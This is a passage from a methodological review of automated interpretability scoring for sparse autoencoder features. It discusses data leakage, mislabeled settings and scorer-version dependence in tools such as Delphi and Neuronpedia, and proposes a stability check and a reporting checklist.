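Delphi also has a setting, center_examples, that does the opposite of what its name suggests. Setting it to True produces passages in which the strongest activation can be anywhere, and setting it to False puts that activation at the centre. In simulation scoring, a rule that always predicts activity at one fixed position, without reading the explanation, scores about zero on the uncentred passages and 0.466 on the centred ones.

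Another fault in Delphi leaks test passages into the explanation stage. Delphi draws both sets of passages with the same random seed, so the explainer has already seen ten of each feature's 50 test examples. Suppose all 50 activate the feature, and the scorer accepts all ten that the explainer saw and 70% of the other 40. It then accepts 38 of the 50, or 76% instead of 70%, which raises the balanced accuracy by 0.03. That is as large as most of the effects Paulo and colleagues found when they changed the explainer's settings, though a leak that affects every setting equally would mostly cancel out in such comparisons.

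The pipeline that van der Ben and colleagues describe may have a more serious version of this problem. In most of their experiments, they give the explainer a feature's ten strongest passages. They say that detection also uses the ten strongest passages as its activating test items, but elsewhere they call the test passages held-out. If these are the same ten, their scores measure how well an explanation fits the passages used to write it.

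Errors can also arise after scoring. When Chen recalculated the scores of Neuronpedia's 1,001 stored runs, 112 differed from the scores displayed on the site. The averages were close (0.838 recalculated, 0.845 displayed), so the discrepancies matter more to someone looking up one feature than to someone comparing SAEs.

Chen's own data had problems of this kind. When Chen tried to build longer passages by joining shorter ones, 359 of 392 came out with corrupted characters. An early set of new passages had too many strong activations near the ends, and Chen discarded it before scoring anything. Simple checks, such as plotting where the strongest activations fall, can catch such errors before they affect results.

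How much a later researcher can check depends on what the original group saved. Chen could check OpenAI's scores exactly but had to reconstruct the marks in Neuronpedia's runs. Chen also had to guess the version of the scoring code, because the site's software doesn't specify which one to install.

### Changing models and SAEs

The models that write and score explanations are part of the measurement, and many of them run only on a company's servers. Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing runs include scores from Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Once a company retires one of these models, nobody can use it to score new passages or explanations. The old scores remain, but adding to them requires a different scorer, and that change alone can shift the average by 0.05. A group that uses an open model such as Llama 3.1 70B can keep a copy and run it again years later.

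Repeating a measurement also requires knowing the exact model version. Van der Ben and colleagues call their scorer Gemini Flash, a name Google has used for several generations of models.

Randomness in a scorer's answers may be a smaller problem. When Chen sent Jev the same questions twice, fewer than 10% of the predictions matched exactly, but the correlation between the two sets was at least 0.995. This test covered only one commercial model giving numerical answers, and a language model that answers yes or no at a temperature of 0.7 could vary more.

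SAE training is also partly random. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2026), which Van der Ben and colleagues cite, Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs that differ only in their random starting values don't learn the same set of features.

If a feature has no counterpart in a retrained SAE, researchers can't compare its scores across the two SAEs, so they can't calculate an ICC for retraining as they can for new passages. They can still compare the SAEs' average scores. Anyone who claims that one SAE design is more interpretable than another should therefore train several SAEs of each design and show that average scores differ more between designs than between copies of the same design.

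### A stability check and a checklist

Van der Ben and colleagues recommend testing the reliability of a set of scores by running the evaluation several times and changing one factor between runs, preferably the draw of passages because this takes the fewest resources. They then recommend calculating the ICC and the lift for the top features, and treat an ICC below 0.5 or a lift below 2 as a warning that the scores or the selected features may be unreliable.

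An ICC of 0.5 is a modest requirement, since half the variation may be noise. Passing the check also doesn't make a score valid, since a rule that classifies fuzzing items by the position of the marks could pass it.

They also propose a list of details that every paper should report:

- the name, size and subject matter of the corpus
- the number of activating passages and how the researchers selected them
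- the number of independent draws
- the name and version of the explainer
- at least one measure of stability

The list leaves out much of what differs between the pipelines described at the start of this section. Papers should also name the scorer and its version, since scores depend on the scorer as well as the explainer. To make a test repeatable, they would also need to report the length and position of the passages, the number and source of the non-activating ones, the rule for placing marks, the formula for the score, and the exact version of the code. Saving every test item with the scorer's answer would let others find faults that a written description would not reveal.

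Running this check on 250 features, with five draws for each and delphi's full 200-passage detection test, would cost about $15 at the prices that Paulo and colleagues give for Llama 70B.
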